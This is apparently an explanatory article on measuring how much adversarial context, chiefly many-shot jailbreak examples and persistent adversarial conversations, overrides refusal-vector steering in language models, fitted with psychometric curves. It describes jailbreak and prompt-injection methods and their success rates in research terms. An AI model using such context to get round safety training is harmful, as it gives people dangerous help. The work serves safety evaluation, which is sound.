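# Measuring when adversarial context overrides safety steering, using psychometric curves

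## What does it mean for context to override safety steering?

Companies train large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon. That training is imperfect. One way to strengthen refusal is safety steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state while it runs so that it refuses more often. Adversarial context is text before a harmful request that makes the model more likely to comply. It overrides steering when a steered model gives harmful help that it would have refused, with the same steering, if the request had come alone.

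The amount of context needed to override safety steering can be measured. Psychophysics, the branch of psychology that studies how sensations depend on physical stimuli, has long had methods for measuring quantities like this.

### Refusal vectors

While a model processes a prompt, it represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called activations. The model's layers run in sequence, and each one uses these lists to compute an update, which it adds to them. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for every possible next token. Changing the activations partway through can therefore change what the model writes.

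To find a change in activations that produces a given behaviour, researchers run the model on one set of prompts that goes with the behaviour and another that doesn't. They record the activations at the same layer and position, average each set, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a difference-in-means vector. For example, if activations had only two numbers, and harmful prompts averaged (3, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1), the vector would be (2, 0). Steering then replaces each activation v with v + m·d, where d is the vector and m is the steering strength. With m = 1, the harmless average (1, 1) becomes the harmful average (3, 1).

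Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) developed an early version of the method in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They used pairs of prompts that contained the same multiple-choice question and differed only in the answer letter at the end, so most of what the prompts had in common cancelled out. Refusal was one of seven behaviours they tried. In a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), the refusing answer had an average probability of 0.78 without steering. Adding the vector raised this to 0.86, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.56. The model was choosing between two letters on 50 questions, which differs considerably from refusing in a real conversation. Larger multipliers also made the model's free-form writing worse, which limits how strong the steering can be in practice.

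Arditi, Obeso and colleagues introduced the familiar form of the refusal vector in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute a candidate vector for every layer and several token positions, then kept the candidate that did best on separate validation prompts. Adding that vector made the models refuse even harmless requests. For example, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

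The method has changed little since. *ALTSTEER* (2026) still uses a difference in means, but it compares harmful prompts the model refuses with harmful prompts it answers. That contrast should capture more of the refusal and less of the harmful subject matter.

A single vector may not be enough, since models refuse for many reasons. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, built vectors for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they pointed in clearly different directions. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and benign requests. With a general safety vector at the strength they report, Llama 3 8B refused 99 of 100 harmful prompts and all 100 benign prompts. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested two small models and found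 that one direction was enough to control refusals that come from safety training. But even five directions together did not reliably control refusals in general contexts, such as when the model is instructed to refuse every request.

So for safety refusals it seems reasonable to treat steering as a single adjustable strength, m. But an m large enough to block every harmful request may block all the harmless ones too. Anyone who uses a refusal vector will want the lowest m that still blocks harmful requests, and that value depends on the context the steering has to withstand. The experiments above provide little evidence about this, because Arditi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both added their vectors to harmless requests with no adversarial context. Their results show that a vector can trigger a refusal, but not whether it can sustain one when the context pushes against it.

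### Examples in the context

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to their parameters, which is called in-context learning. For example, a model that has just seen a dozen English sentences with French translations will probably translate the thirteenth. Models can also learn in this way from examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, and a large number of these examples can override safety training.

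The first systematic study of this effect at long context lengths came from Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. A jailbreak is any technique for getting round a model's safety training, and a "shot" is one example. On several tasks with Claude 2.0, then a current model from the AI company Anthropic, Anil and colleagues found that five examples had no effect and 256 worked consistently. In between, the effect grew along a power law. If P is the probability of a particular harmful reply after N examples, then on average

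−log P = C·N^(−α) + K

where C sets the starting level, α sets how fast the model learns from the examples, and K is whatever remains however many examples there are. With K at zero and α at 0.5 (a value chosen here for easy arithmetic), four times as many examples always halves −log P.

The equation helped the researchers see that more safety training raised C but left α about the same. The model needed more examples before it complied, but it still complied eventually. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, reports that training a model to refuse such prompts "merely delayed" the failure. Screening and modifying the prompt before the model received it worked better, in one case cutting the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

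Claude 2.0 is obsolete, and newer models vary in how easily examples override their safety steering. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026) tested four open models on 1,404 harmful requests, with up to 128 examples in context. Compliance generally rose with the share of harmful examples in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B, but stayed low throughout in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. This suggests that examples often override safety steering, but not in every model.

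They also found that compliance depends on more than the number of examples. Adding harmless examples to a fixed number of harmful ones reduced compliance in Llama and Gemma, made no detectable difference in OLMo, and raised compliance very slightly in GPT-OSS. Reordering the same examples changed Gemma's compliance rate by as much as 35 percentage points. A context amount N is therefore well defined only if the experimenter holds the kind and order of the examples fixed.

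Both studies concern refusal, but they tested examples against training alone, without adding a refusal vector. It is reasonable to guess that examples would weaken steering in the same way, but this needs its own test.

### Log-odds

Probabilities are an awkward scale for comparing two opposing influences. A push that takes compliance from 50% to 73% can't add another 23 points to a model that already complies 95% of the time. Statisticians get round this by working in log-odds. The odds of an event are p/(1−p), where p is its probability, and the log-odds, L, are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The logistic function converts back:

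p = 1/(1 + e^(−L))

| Log-odds of compliance | Odds | Compliance probability |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | about 1 to 55 | 0.018 |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | about 7 to 1 | 0.88 |

The same increase in log-odds can raise the probability by very different amounts, depending on where it starts. Going from −4 to −3 raises the probability from 0.018 to only 0.047, while going from 0 to 1 raises it from 0.5 to 0.73. If every example in the context added the same amount to the log-odds, plotting the probability of compliance against the number of examples would give an S-shaped curve that hardly rises at first, then climbs quickly, then levels off near 1.

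An experiment has found something close to this. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of answers that fit a persona, such as a narcissist, and measured how often the model's own yes/no answers matched the persona. The match rate followed an S-shaped curve once they rescaled the number of examples to allow for diminishing returns, and adding a steering vector shifted the curve. The experiment is unusually relevant here because it varied context and steering together. But adopting a persona on a questionnaire isn't the same as giving someone harmful help, so any lesson for refusal is an analogy.

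### Curves from yes/no answers

Psychophysicists face a similar measurement problem. A person who is played the same very faint tone many times will report hearing it on some occasions and not on others. The probability of a "yes" rises gradually with loudness, with no sharp line between audible and inaudible. Researchers can learn almost nothing about that probability from one answer, but they can learn a good deal by fitting a smooth curve to many answers at many loudness levels, because every answer helps to fix the position of the whole curve.

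*Characteristics of current perception produced by intermediate-frequency contact currents in healthy adults* follows the usual routine. The experimenters applied electric currents of different strengths to volunteers and recorded, 20 times per condition, whether the person felt anything. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the 20 answers and defined the threshold as the current the person would be expected to feel half the time. If the curve was too shallow, they collected 20 more answers, and if it still fitted badly, they dropped the condition.

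Thresholds can differ greatly between observers. *Retinal and post-retinal contributions to the quantum efficiency of the human eye* estimated how many photons had to reach each participant's eye for them to see a flash half the time, and the estimates ranged from 181 to 3,051.

Such a curve is called a psychometric function. *The psychometric function* (Wichmann and Hill, 2001) describes it as relating an observer's performance to an independent variable, "usually some physical quantity of a stimulus". The word "usually" allows for other variables, such as the amount of context. A common form, used for instance in *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Metacognitive Processes in Sequential Decision-Making*, is the logistic function with L = s(x − x0), where x is the stimulus level, x0 is the level at which both answers are equally likely, and s is the steepness.

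In steering, the steered model is the observer, the number of harmful examples is the stimulus, and compliance is the "yes". The same mathematics applies, but the randomness has a different source. A person can answer the same faint tone differently on two trials, whereas a model that always picks its most probable next token, the setting Arditi and colleagues used, should give the same reply to the same prompt every time. The variation then comes from using different requests and examples, so the curve describes a collection of prompts rather than variation within one observer. Dai and Patel let the model choose its tokens partly at random, so its replies to the same prompt can also vary, as a person's do.

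### Why one success rate is not enough

Safety researchers often report an attack success rate: the share of harmful requests that a model complies with under a given attack. Suppose someone tests two refusal vectors, A and B, with 16 harmful examples in the context, and finds a rate of 1.8% for both. Suppose also that each further example adds 0.25 to the log-odds of compliance under A, and 0.05 under B. (The numbers are invented, and the straight-line growth leaves out diminishing returns.)

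| Harmful examples | Compliance with vector A | Compliance with vector B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.8% |
| 16 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 32 | 50% | 3.9% |
| 40 | 88% | 5.7% |
| 96 | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 136 | over 99.9% | 88% |

Vector A has even odds of being overridden at 32 examples, and vector B at 96. Testing at 16 examples doesn't reveal a difference between them. Testing with no examples, if the test were large enough to detect the difference, would show A performing better, even though A fails first as examples are added.

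Small samples also hide differences between vectors. Two vectors might leave the log-odds of compliance at −6 and −10 when the request comes alone, which are true rates of about 0.25% and 0.005%. A test of 100 requests would most likely find no compliance with either. But if each example added to the prompt raised the log-odds by 0.1, the first vector would reach even odds at 60 examples and the second at 100. Anil and colleagues avoided this problem by reading probabilities directly from the model instead of counting successes, so they could detect changes while successes were still very rare. They concluded that the trend across context lengths gives more useful feedback on a defence than the success rate does.

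Real models do separate in this way, at least without steering. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had a second copy of each model play a persistent adversarial user, and a separate classifier judged whether each reply was safe. On a weapons-related request, all three models' first replies were safe 100% of the time. By the 11th message after the request, the rates had fallen to 61% for Llama 3.2 3B, 55% for GPT-OSS-20B and 52% for Gemma 4 26B, and by the 101st they were 44%, 38% and 36%. On a medical request, Llama's rate started higher than GPT-OSS's (100% versus 90%) but ended lower (22% versus 28%).

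These gaps are modest, and since each model faced a copy of itself, some of the difference may come from how well each one plays the adversary. The fall from the first reply to the last is much harder to dismiss, and nobody could have predicted it from the first-turn scores.

A fitted curve could show things that a single rate can't. It could show how much context it takes to override a particular refusal vector, and whether the model starts complying gradually or within a few examples. It could also show whether doubling the steering strength increases the amount of context needed or makes the curve less steep. Finally, it could show whether context and steering each contribute a fixed amount to the log-odds, so that someone who had measured them separately could predict which would have the stronger effect when both are present.

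## How do threshold, slope and lapse rate describe the point of override?

A curve that climbs from 0 to 1 needs two numbers, one for where it climbs and one for how steeply. Measurements of a steered model need two more. The model may comply with a few harmful requests that come with no adversarial context at all, and it may go on refusing others however much context it receives. Psychophysicists have the same trouble with human observers, so their standard curve has four parameters:

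P(comply) = g + (1 − g − λ)·F(s(x − x50))

F is an S-shaped function from 0 to 1 (here the logistic), x is the amount of context on the experimenter's chosen scale, and x50 is the threshold on that scale. The formula comes from Wichmann and Hill (2000), *The psychometric function I*, the manuscript of their 2001 paper. They wrote it for human observers, so using it for refusal is an analogy.

### What each parameter means for a refusal vector

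At the threshold, x50, F equals one half. Converting x50 back into a number of examples gives N50, which measures how much adversarial context the steering can withstand.

The slope s is how much the log-odds of F rise per unit of x. If s is high, the steered model goes from nearly always refusing to nearly always complying within a few examples, so anyone watching its compliance rate gets little warning.

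The floor g is the rate of compliance that doesn't depend on context. The compliance rate at zero examples is slightly higher than g, because F is small there but not zero.

The lapse rate λ sets the curve's ceiling at 1 − λ. In experiments on people, a lapse is a trial where the participant blinks or presses the wrong key, which can happen however strong the stimulus is. For a refusal vector, λ is the share of outcomes that stay non-compliant however much adversarial context there is.

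Wichmann and Hill call the values of g and λ "of secondary scientific interest", since psychophysicists want to study the senses rather than lapses caused by things like blinking. In safety steering, though, if a vector really does block 20% of harmful requests in any context, that may be its most useful property. But λ also includes failures unrelated to safety, such as gibberish and scoring errors, so someone needs to check the replies behind a high λ before treating it as a good result.

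The constant K in Anil and colleagues' power law limits P much as the lapse rate λ does, since P approaches e^(−K) as N grows. A K of 0.22 would give a ceiling of 0.80, the same as λ = 0.20. This comparison holds only if there is essentially one way to word the reply, such as "yes". For longer replies, K also reflects the many other ways the model could have worded the same harmful answer.

### A worked example

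Suppose x is the square root of N, so that each extra example counts for less than the one before. A different scale would change the slope. Let x50 = 6 (36 examples), s = 1, g = 0.02 and λ = 0.20.

At 36 examples, F is 0.5 and compliance is 0.02 + 0.78 × 0.5 = 0.41. So at the threshold the model still refuses more often than it complies. To find where raw compliance reaches 50%, solve for F:

F = (0.50 − 0.02)/0.78 = 0.615

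The log-odds of 0.615 are 0.47, so x = 6.47 and N is about 42.

The same data therefore give two valid points of override, an N50 of 36 examples and a raw 50% crossing at 42. The raw crossing is useful in practice because it shows how many examples make this model more likely than not to comply, but it depends on the ceiling. If λ were above 0.5, raw compliance would never reach 50%, while N50 would still be 36. N50 is better for comparing refusal vectors because it doesn't change when the scoring method or the set of requests adds failures unrelated to context.

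The floor and the ceiling also make the raw curve shallower. In *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments*, Rinderknecht, Lambercy and Gassert (2018) studied people judging the angle of their own wrist, and multiplied the gradient of the underlying curve by 1 − g − λ to get the gradient of the raw curve. A logistic curve with s = 1 has a gradient of 0.25 at its midpoint, so raw compliance rises there by about 20 percentage points per unit of x instead of 25.

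### Fitting the curve to yes/no outcomes

Nobody observes P directly. An experimenter sees that, say, 8 out of 10 requests succeeded at some context amount, and has to work back to the curve. The standard method is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values under which the observed outcomes would have been most probable. If k of the n replies at a given context amount comply, and the curve predicts a compliance probability of P there, that context amount contributes

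k·ln P + (n − k)·ln(1 − P)

to the total, apart from a constant that doesn't depend on the parameters. A computer adds this up over all the context amounts and adjusts the parameters until the total is as high as it can get.

Suppose 8 out of 10 requests succeed at 144 examples. The curve in the worked example predicts P = 0.80 there, so these outcomes contribute 8 ln 0.80 + 2 ln 0.20, or about −5.0, to the log-likelihood. The same curve with λ set to zero predicts P = 0.998, and the contribution is about −12.1. Nearly all of that comes from the two refusals, each of which has a probability of about 1 in 400 under the second curve. The outcomes are more than 1,000 times as probable under the first curve.

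The formula assumes that each reply is independent. If the model always picks its most probable next token, repeated runs of one prompt aren't separate trials, and counting them that way makes an experimenter far too confident in the result. Replies to the same request with different amounts of context are probably correlated as well.

Maximum likelihood can also produce impossible estimates, such as a negative lapse rate. Wichmann and Hill prevent this by restricting λ to between 0 and 0.06. They reason that a person with a higher rate needs more encouragement or may need to be replaced. That limit would be a mistake here, because a steered model with a λ of 0.20 might be working as intended.

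### What goes wrong without a lapse rate

Fixing the lapse rate, λ, at zero, as many experimenters used to do, can badly distort the fitted slope. In an example from Wichmann and Hill, an observer has done 299 of 300 trials of a visual detection task, in six blocks at different stimulus strengths, and has made no errors in the last and easiest block. The fitted slope is 1.045. On the final trial the observer blinks, has to guess, and guesses wrong. The slope drops to 0.560 if λ is fixed at zero, but is 1.062 if λ is free to vary.

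So one trial in 300 can almost halve the slope. This happens because, as in the calculation above, a curve with no lapses gives almost no probability to an error at a high stimulus level, and the fit can raise that probability only by flattening the curve.

To calculate the damage in the worked example, suppose an experimenter runs the same large number of trials at each of 0, 4, 16, 36, 64, 100 and 144 examples, and fits the curve with the correct floor but with λ = 0.

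| Harmful examples | True compliance | Best fit with λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 4% |
| 4 | 3% | 8% |
| 16 | 11% | 17% |
| 36 | 41% | 34% |
| 64 | 71% | 57% |
| 100 | 79% | 78% |
| 144 | 80% | 90% |
| 256 (not tested) | 80% | 98% |

The fit puts the threshold at about 56 examples instead of 36, which makes the steering look more durable than it is. It puts the slope at about 0.49 instead of 1, which makes a fairly sudden override look gradual. It also predicts that nearly every request will succeed at 256 examples, although a fifth of them never will.

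Wichmann and Hill ran 672,000 simulated experiments with true lapse rates between 0 and 0.05, and compared fits that fixed the lapse rate λ at zero with fits that let it vary. Fixing λ at zero lowered the estimated slope by up to 30%, and adding trials hardly changed this error. More trials did narrow the confidence intervals, so with 960 trials the true value often lay outside the 95% interval. Fixing λ at a small positive number worked only if that number was within about 0.01 of the true lapse rate.

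Wichmann and Hill note that in yes/no experiments, an unexpected "yes" at a very low stimulus level distorts the fit just as an unexpected "no" does at a high one. Compliance is a yes/no outcome, so if an experimenter fixes the floor, g, at zero, a single unexpected compliance with no adversarial context can flatten the whole curve.

Wichmann and Hill concluded that letting λ vary makes the estimates of threshold and slope essentially unbiased. Nicolaas Prins disagreed in *The psychometric function: The lapse rate revisited* (2012). Prins repeated the simulations and confirmed that fixing λ at zero causes serious bias, but found that significant bias remained in both threshold and slope when λ was free to vary. Prins writes in *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate* that the bias is especially bad when an adaptive procedure chooses the stimulus levels, and that freeing λ can make it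 worse.

The disagreement seems to arise from where the trials are placed. The documentation for the Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for fitting these curves, warns that if few or no trials fall near the ceiling, the data contain "virtually no information about the lapse rate". Fitting the lapse rate as a free parameter when the data can't constrain it makes its estimate unstable, which makes the threshold and slope estimates unstable too.

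In the worked example, an experimenter who stopped at 16 examples would need tens of thousands of trials to tell the true curve from one with no lapses and a slightly higher threshold. The true curve, with a threshold of 36 and a λ of 0.20, predicts 11.3% compliance at 16 examples. A curve with a threshold of 39 and no lapses predicts 11.5%, and the two are even closer at 0 and 4 examples. At 144 examples, the true curve predicts 80% compliance and the other nearly 100%, so a few dozen requests would be enough to distinguish them.

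λ is harder still to estimate accurately. Wichmann and Hill warn that their own estimates of it are poor, because lapses are rare and only those at high stimulus levels affect the fit. If the true rate is 2%, there is a 36% chance that 50 trials at the ceiling will contain no lapses. Larger lapse rates are easier to estimate. With 100 requests at the ceiling and a λ of 0.20, the margin of error is about plus or minus 8 percentage points. *ALINE* (2025) trained a neural network to choose informative stimulus levels. In simulations, the network chose different levels for estimating threshold and slope than for estimating floor and lapse rate, where it picked very easy stimuli at the extremes. Safety evaluators should care about λ for its own sake, so they need to set aside trials for it at very large context amounts.

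Prins suggests, as one remedy, fitting all the conditions of an experiment together with a single shared lapse rate. This is sensible when one person does several versions of a task. It's riskier when one model is tested at several steering strengths, because strong steering degrades the model's writing, and λ may well rise with m. If the fit forces λ to be the same at every strength, any real difference in λ will show up as a false change in threshold or slope.

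### Scoring the replies

All of this assumes that someone has labelled each reply as compliant or not. The three common ways of labelling each have their own errors.

The fastest way to score compliance is to look at the probabilities of the first token. If the model puts most of its probability on words like "Sure" rather than "Sorry", the scorer counts this as compliance. Each run gives a probability instead of a single yes or no, so this method needs far fewer trials. But it assumes that the first word shows whether the model will comply, which is doubtful for reasoning models because they write a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to resist jailbreaks, then gave it a chain of thought that already planned to explain how to make methamphetamine.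 The model refused in the first sentence of its answer. They also cite work showing the reverse, where a model recognises a request as harmful early in its reasoning and then talks itself into complying. The opening tokens would give the wrong label in both cases.

A second method is to search each reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't help with that". This takes little compute and is easy to reproduce. But it counts a refusal in unusual words as compliance, which raises the floor, and it counts a reply that apologises and then helps as a refusal, which raises the lapse rate. Matching words works better when the attacker wants one particular output than when the attacker wants harmful help, which has no fixed wording. When Shah and colleagues tested prompt injection, where the attacker hides an instruction in the data a model is reading, they counted an attack as successful if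 the reply began with some form of the word "Hacked".

The third method is to have another language model judge the reply. In their jailbreak tests, Shah and colleagues used the StrongREJECT evaluator, a model fine-tuned for this purpose, and counted a score of at least 0.5 as a success.

A judge's errors have the same mathematical form as floor and lapse. Let θ be the true compliance rate, q1 the chance that the judge correctly labels a compliant reply, and q0 the chance that it correctly labels a non-compliant one. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the classical formula for the rate p that the judge reports:

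p = (1 − q0) + (q0 + q1 − 1)·θ

If θ follows an S-curve from 0 to 1, then p follows the same curve with a floor of 1 − q0 and a lapse rate of 1 − q1. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong factual answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. With the same error rates, a judge of harmful compliance would report 30% compliance for a model that never complied and 90% for one that always did.

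Applied to the worked example, a judge that wrongly flags 2% of refusals and misses 10% of compliant replies would account for the entire floor and half of the lapse rate. Solving the formula for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q0 − 1)/(q0 + q1 − 1)

At the ceiling, the corrected rate is (0.80 + 0.98 − 1)/0.88 = 0.89, so the model would be withholding help about 11% of the time rather than the observed 20%. The threshold and slope of the underlying curve don't change, as long as the judge makes errors at the same rate at every context amount.

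That condition may not hold, because steered replies can be rambling and strange, and a judge probably won't handle them exactly as well as ordinary ones. To find q0 and q1, someone has to label a sample of replies by hand, and they may do this only once, on unsteered replies, and reuse the figures for every steering strength. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines what happens when several models share one calibration. Any mismatch in the judge's error rates is divided by q0 + q1 − 1, so a weak judge amplifies it. For the judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers, this divisor is 0.6. If its true false-alarm rate on steered replies were 33% instead of 30%, the "corrected" compliance of a model that never complied would be 5%.

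If the cut-off is lowered from 0.5 to 0.3, vaguer help counts as compliance, which tends to raise the floor and lower the lapse rate. If replies become gradually more detailed as examples are added, the lower cut-off also moves the threshold to fewer examples. N50 therefore depends on the scoring rule as well as the model and the refusal vector.

Some lapses would occur even with a perfect judge. If strong steering turns 5% of replies into nonsense at every context amount, those replies contain no harmful help and add about 0.05 to λ. Requests that the model never grants also raise λ, by 0.15 if they make up 15 of the 100 requests in a test set. Requests that the model always grants, perhaps because they're hardly harmful, raise the floor in the same way.

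Repeating the requests with fresh examples and random token sampling can separate these cases. Suppose that 20% of replies are non-compliant at 256 examples, so the fitted λ is 0.20 whatever the cause. If the same requests fail every time, the vector (or the model's own training) protects against those requests in particular. If different requests fail each time, the cause is more likely to be gibberish or random refusals, which offer little protection because an attacker could ask again. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of failure, at least one of two attempts will succeed 96% of the time.

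### Are lapses just inattention?

Experiments on rats suggest that λ is often more than the roughly constant nuisance that the traditional explanation of lapses implies. On that explanation, people and animals lapse because they weren't paying attention or slipped when responding.

Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, trained rats to judge whether a series of clicks, flashes or both was faster or slower than 12.5 per second, and to go right or left for a drop of water. Across 17 rats and 347,537 trials, the two lapse rates (one at each end of the curve) added up to 0.21 on average with sound alone, 0.17 with light alone and 0.06 with both. A fixed rate of slips can't explain this difference, but inattention might, if rats attend more closely when they get light and sound together.

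To test whether lapses came from inattention, Pisupati and colleagues mixed in trials where the flashes always came at 12 per second, too close to the boundary to be of much use. These trials had as much light and sound as the ordinary combined ones, and a rat couldn't tell them apart without attending. Inattention should therefore have produced the same lapse rate in both, but the rats lapsed more when the flashes were uninformative.

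Pisupati and colleagues explain lapses as a form of exploration. A rat that isn't certain which action brings the most reward will sometimes try the one that looks worse, in case its reward has changed, and it does this more when the evidence is poor. If so, changing the reward on one side should change the lapses on that side only. When three rats received 1.5 times as much water for correct choices on the right, they lapsed less on the fast trials, where right was correct, and no differently on the slow ones. Another three received 1.5 times less and lapsed more on the fast trials, again with no change on the slow ones. Five rats that had a 50% chance of a reward for wrongly going left on fast trials also lapsed more on those trials alone. Inattention should have affected both ends of the curve. Clumsiness wasn't the cause either, because the rats were about 99% correct on easy trials where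 a light marked the correct port, whatever the rewards.

The reward experiments used only a few rats each, but their results agree, and general inattention does not easily explain any of them. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* (Gupta, DePasquale and colleagues, 2024) proposes a rival explanation that does not require exploration. In this account, an animal gathers evidence until the total reaches one of two bounds, and the results of previous trials shift its starting point. A rat that was just rewarded for choosing right starts closer to the "right" bound. If the shift is large enough, the rat can reach the wrong bound before strong evidence can correct it.

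In this model, each starting point has its own curve with no lapses. Averaging these curves produces one that approaches its limits so slowly that an ordinary fit gives it a lapse rate. Gupta and colleagues call these apparent lapses, and reserve "true lapses" for trials in which the rat ignores the evidence. They analysed 152 rats, averaging about 37,500 trials each, and adding history to their model improved the fit for 147 of them. On average, 17% of a rat's lapses (standard deviation 12 points) varied with trial history and so could be due to it. Six other rats, in a reaction-time version of the task, made errors faster than correct choices, as expected if errors happen when the starting point is already near the wrong bound.

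It isn't clear which explanation is better. Pisupati and colleagues also found that lapses depended on the last trial's outcome, which they interpreted as rats updating their estimates of the rewards. Gupta and colleagues' model also predicts more apparent lapses when the evidence is noisier, so the test with uninformative flashes doesn't decide between the two explanations. Gupta and colleagues don't rule out inattention as the source of some true lapses either, because a version of their model that included it fitted about as well as one with slips. Both studies make it hard to treat the lapse rate as a constant unrelated to the decision. Pisupati and colleagues needed to fit a separate lapse rate for each condition. Without separate rates, the rats' combined use of light and sound looked better than the theoretical maximum, which shows that misestimating lapses can create false interactions.

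The fitted lapse rate, λ, can be above zero even when no separate lapse process exists, in which case it describes the shape of the curve rather than how often something went wrong. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (Zhang, 2025) derives the best way to respond when telling similar stimuli apart takes effort, which is an S-shaped curve that never quite reaches 0 or 1. Zhang simulated 100 choices at each of 19 stimulus levels and fitted the four-parameter curve. As the reward for a correct choice rose from 20 to 160 in the model's units, the fitted lapse rate at each end fell from about 0.21 to 0.009 and the slope doubled, while the threshold stayed at the midpoint. These results come from theory and simulation, so they don't show that paying people more has this effect.

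Much of this psychology has no counterpart in a steered model. The model doesn't blink or press the wrong key. It receives no reward while it's answering, so it has nothing to gain from exploring and no incentive that an experimenter could raise. If each request goes into a fresh prompt, the model has no memory of the previous trial, and the kind of history that Gupta and colleagues studied can't affect it. (It could if the experimenter put several requests in one conversation.)

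In Pisupati and colleagues' model, a rat chooses its action by a softmax, a rule that turns the estimated value of each option into a probability. The difference between the values is limited, so the better option's probability never reaches 1. The same arithmetic applies to language models, which use a softmax to turn scores into probabilities for the next token. If adversarial context can raise the score for complying only up to a point, the probability of compliance will have a ceiling below 1, even without anything resembling a lapse of attention.

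The averaging problem also applies here, and it may be the more serious one. Suppose that 80% of requests have a threshold of 36 examples and the other 20% have a threshold of 196, all with s = 1 on the square-root scale and no floor or lapses. An experimenter who stops at 100 examples will see compliance level off at about 79% and conclude that the refusal vector permanently protects a fifth of the requests. At 256 examples, compliance would be 98%. Averaging over different orders of the same examples could have a similar effect, since each order may have its own threshold. The same uncertainty applies to GPT-OSS-20B, which mostly kept refusing in Dai and Patel's unsteered tests with up to 128 examples. Its lapse rate might be close to 1, or its threshold might be several hundred examples, and we can't tell which from a curve that stops at 128.

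## Does steering move the threshold or change the slope?

Fitting a curve at each steering strength shows how a refusal vector raises N50. The vector might lower the log-odds of compliance by a fixed amount, which would only postpone the override, because enough examples will outweigh it. Or it might reduce the effect of each example, which could in principle prevent the override altogether but would do nothing against a harmful request that comes without examples.

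Bigelow and colleagues built a model in which steering changes the log-odds by a fixed amount, and tested it on personas. The derivation below applies this model to compliance by analogy.

### Context as evidence

The model starts from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis in the light of some evidence. For refusal, one hypothesis is that the text is a conversation in which the assistant complies with harmful requests. The other is that it's a conversation in which the assistant refuses them. In terms of odds, the rule is

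odds after the examples = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the examples are in a compliant conversation than in a refusing one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds after = log-odds before + log of the likelihood ratio

Suppose the log-odds of compliance before any examples (the prior) are −4. If an example of compliance is 2.7 times as probable in a compliant conversation as in a non-compliant one, it adds about 1 to the log-odds. Four such examples bring the model to about even odds.

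If the examples are independent, an ideal Bayesian reasoner gives each one the same weight. Language models seem to get less out of each further example, so Bigelow and colleagues discount the later ones. In the notation used here, the nth example adds A·n^(−δ) to the log-odds, where A sets the weight of the first example and δ sets how fast the returns diminish. Adding up N examples gives approximately

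A·N^(1−δ)/(1−δ) = k·N^(1−δ)

With δ = 0, every example counts equally. With δ = 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of N, so doubling it takes four times as many examples.

Bigelow and colleagues took the form of the discount from earlier power laws, including the one in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, and estimated δ from their data. The discount doesn't follow from Bayes' rule, so a good fit is evidence that log-odds grow this way, but weaker evidence that the model is doing anything like Bayesian inference.

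### Steering as a change in the prior

For steering, Bigelow and colleagues rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes a concept as a direction in its activations. If that's right, a weighted sum of the activations gives the log-odds of the concept.

Suppose a model has only two activations, its refusal vector is (2, 0), and its log-odds of compliance equal a constant minus the first activation. Adding m·(2, 0) raises the first activation by 2m, so it lowers the log-odds by 2m, whatever the activations were before. With thousands of activations, if the log-odds are still linear in them, steering changes the log-odds by −a·m for some fixed a.

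Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a change in the prior because its effect is the same for every prompt. A constant extra piece of evidence would have the same effect on the log-odds, so we couldn't distinguish the two by measuring compliance. The important assumption is that the effect of steering doesn't depend on the number of examples.

Putting the two influences together gives the joint model:

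Log-odds of compliance = b + k·N^(1−δ) − a·m

b is the baseline log-odds, with no examples and no steering. The signs in Bigelow and colleagues' paper vary between equations, and in their experiment a positive strength pushes the model towards the persona. In the version above, positive log-odds always favour compliance and a larger m pushes harder towards refusal.

At the threshold the log-odds are zero, so

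N50 = ((a·m − b)/k)^(1/(1−δ))

If b is greater than a·m, the model complies more often than not without any examples, and there is no threshold to find.

The joint model has no floor (g) or lapse rate (λ). It predicts that compliance approaches 100% at every steering strength, which may be wrong for refusal. An experimenter could use the joint model for the log-odds of F, the underlying S-curve, and estimate g and λ alongside it.

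### Why the answer depends on the scale

Let b = −4, k = 1, δ = 0.5 and a = 2. Then N50 is (4 + 2m)², and the slopes at the threshold are as follows.

| Steering strength m | Compliance with no examples | N50 | Slope per unit of √N | Slope per unit of ln N | Slope per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 16 | 1 | 2 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.25% | 36 | 1 | 3 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.03% | 64 | 1 | 4 | 0.063 |

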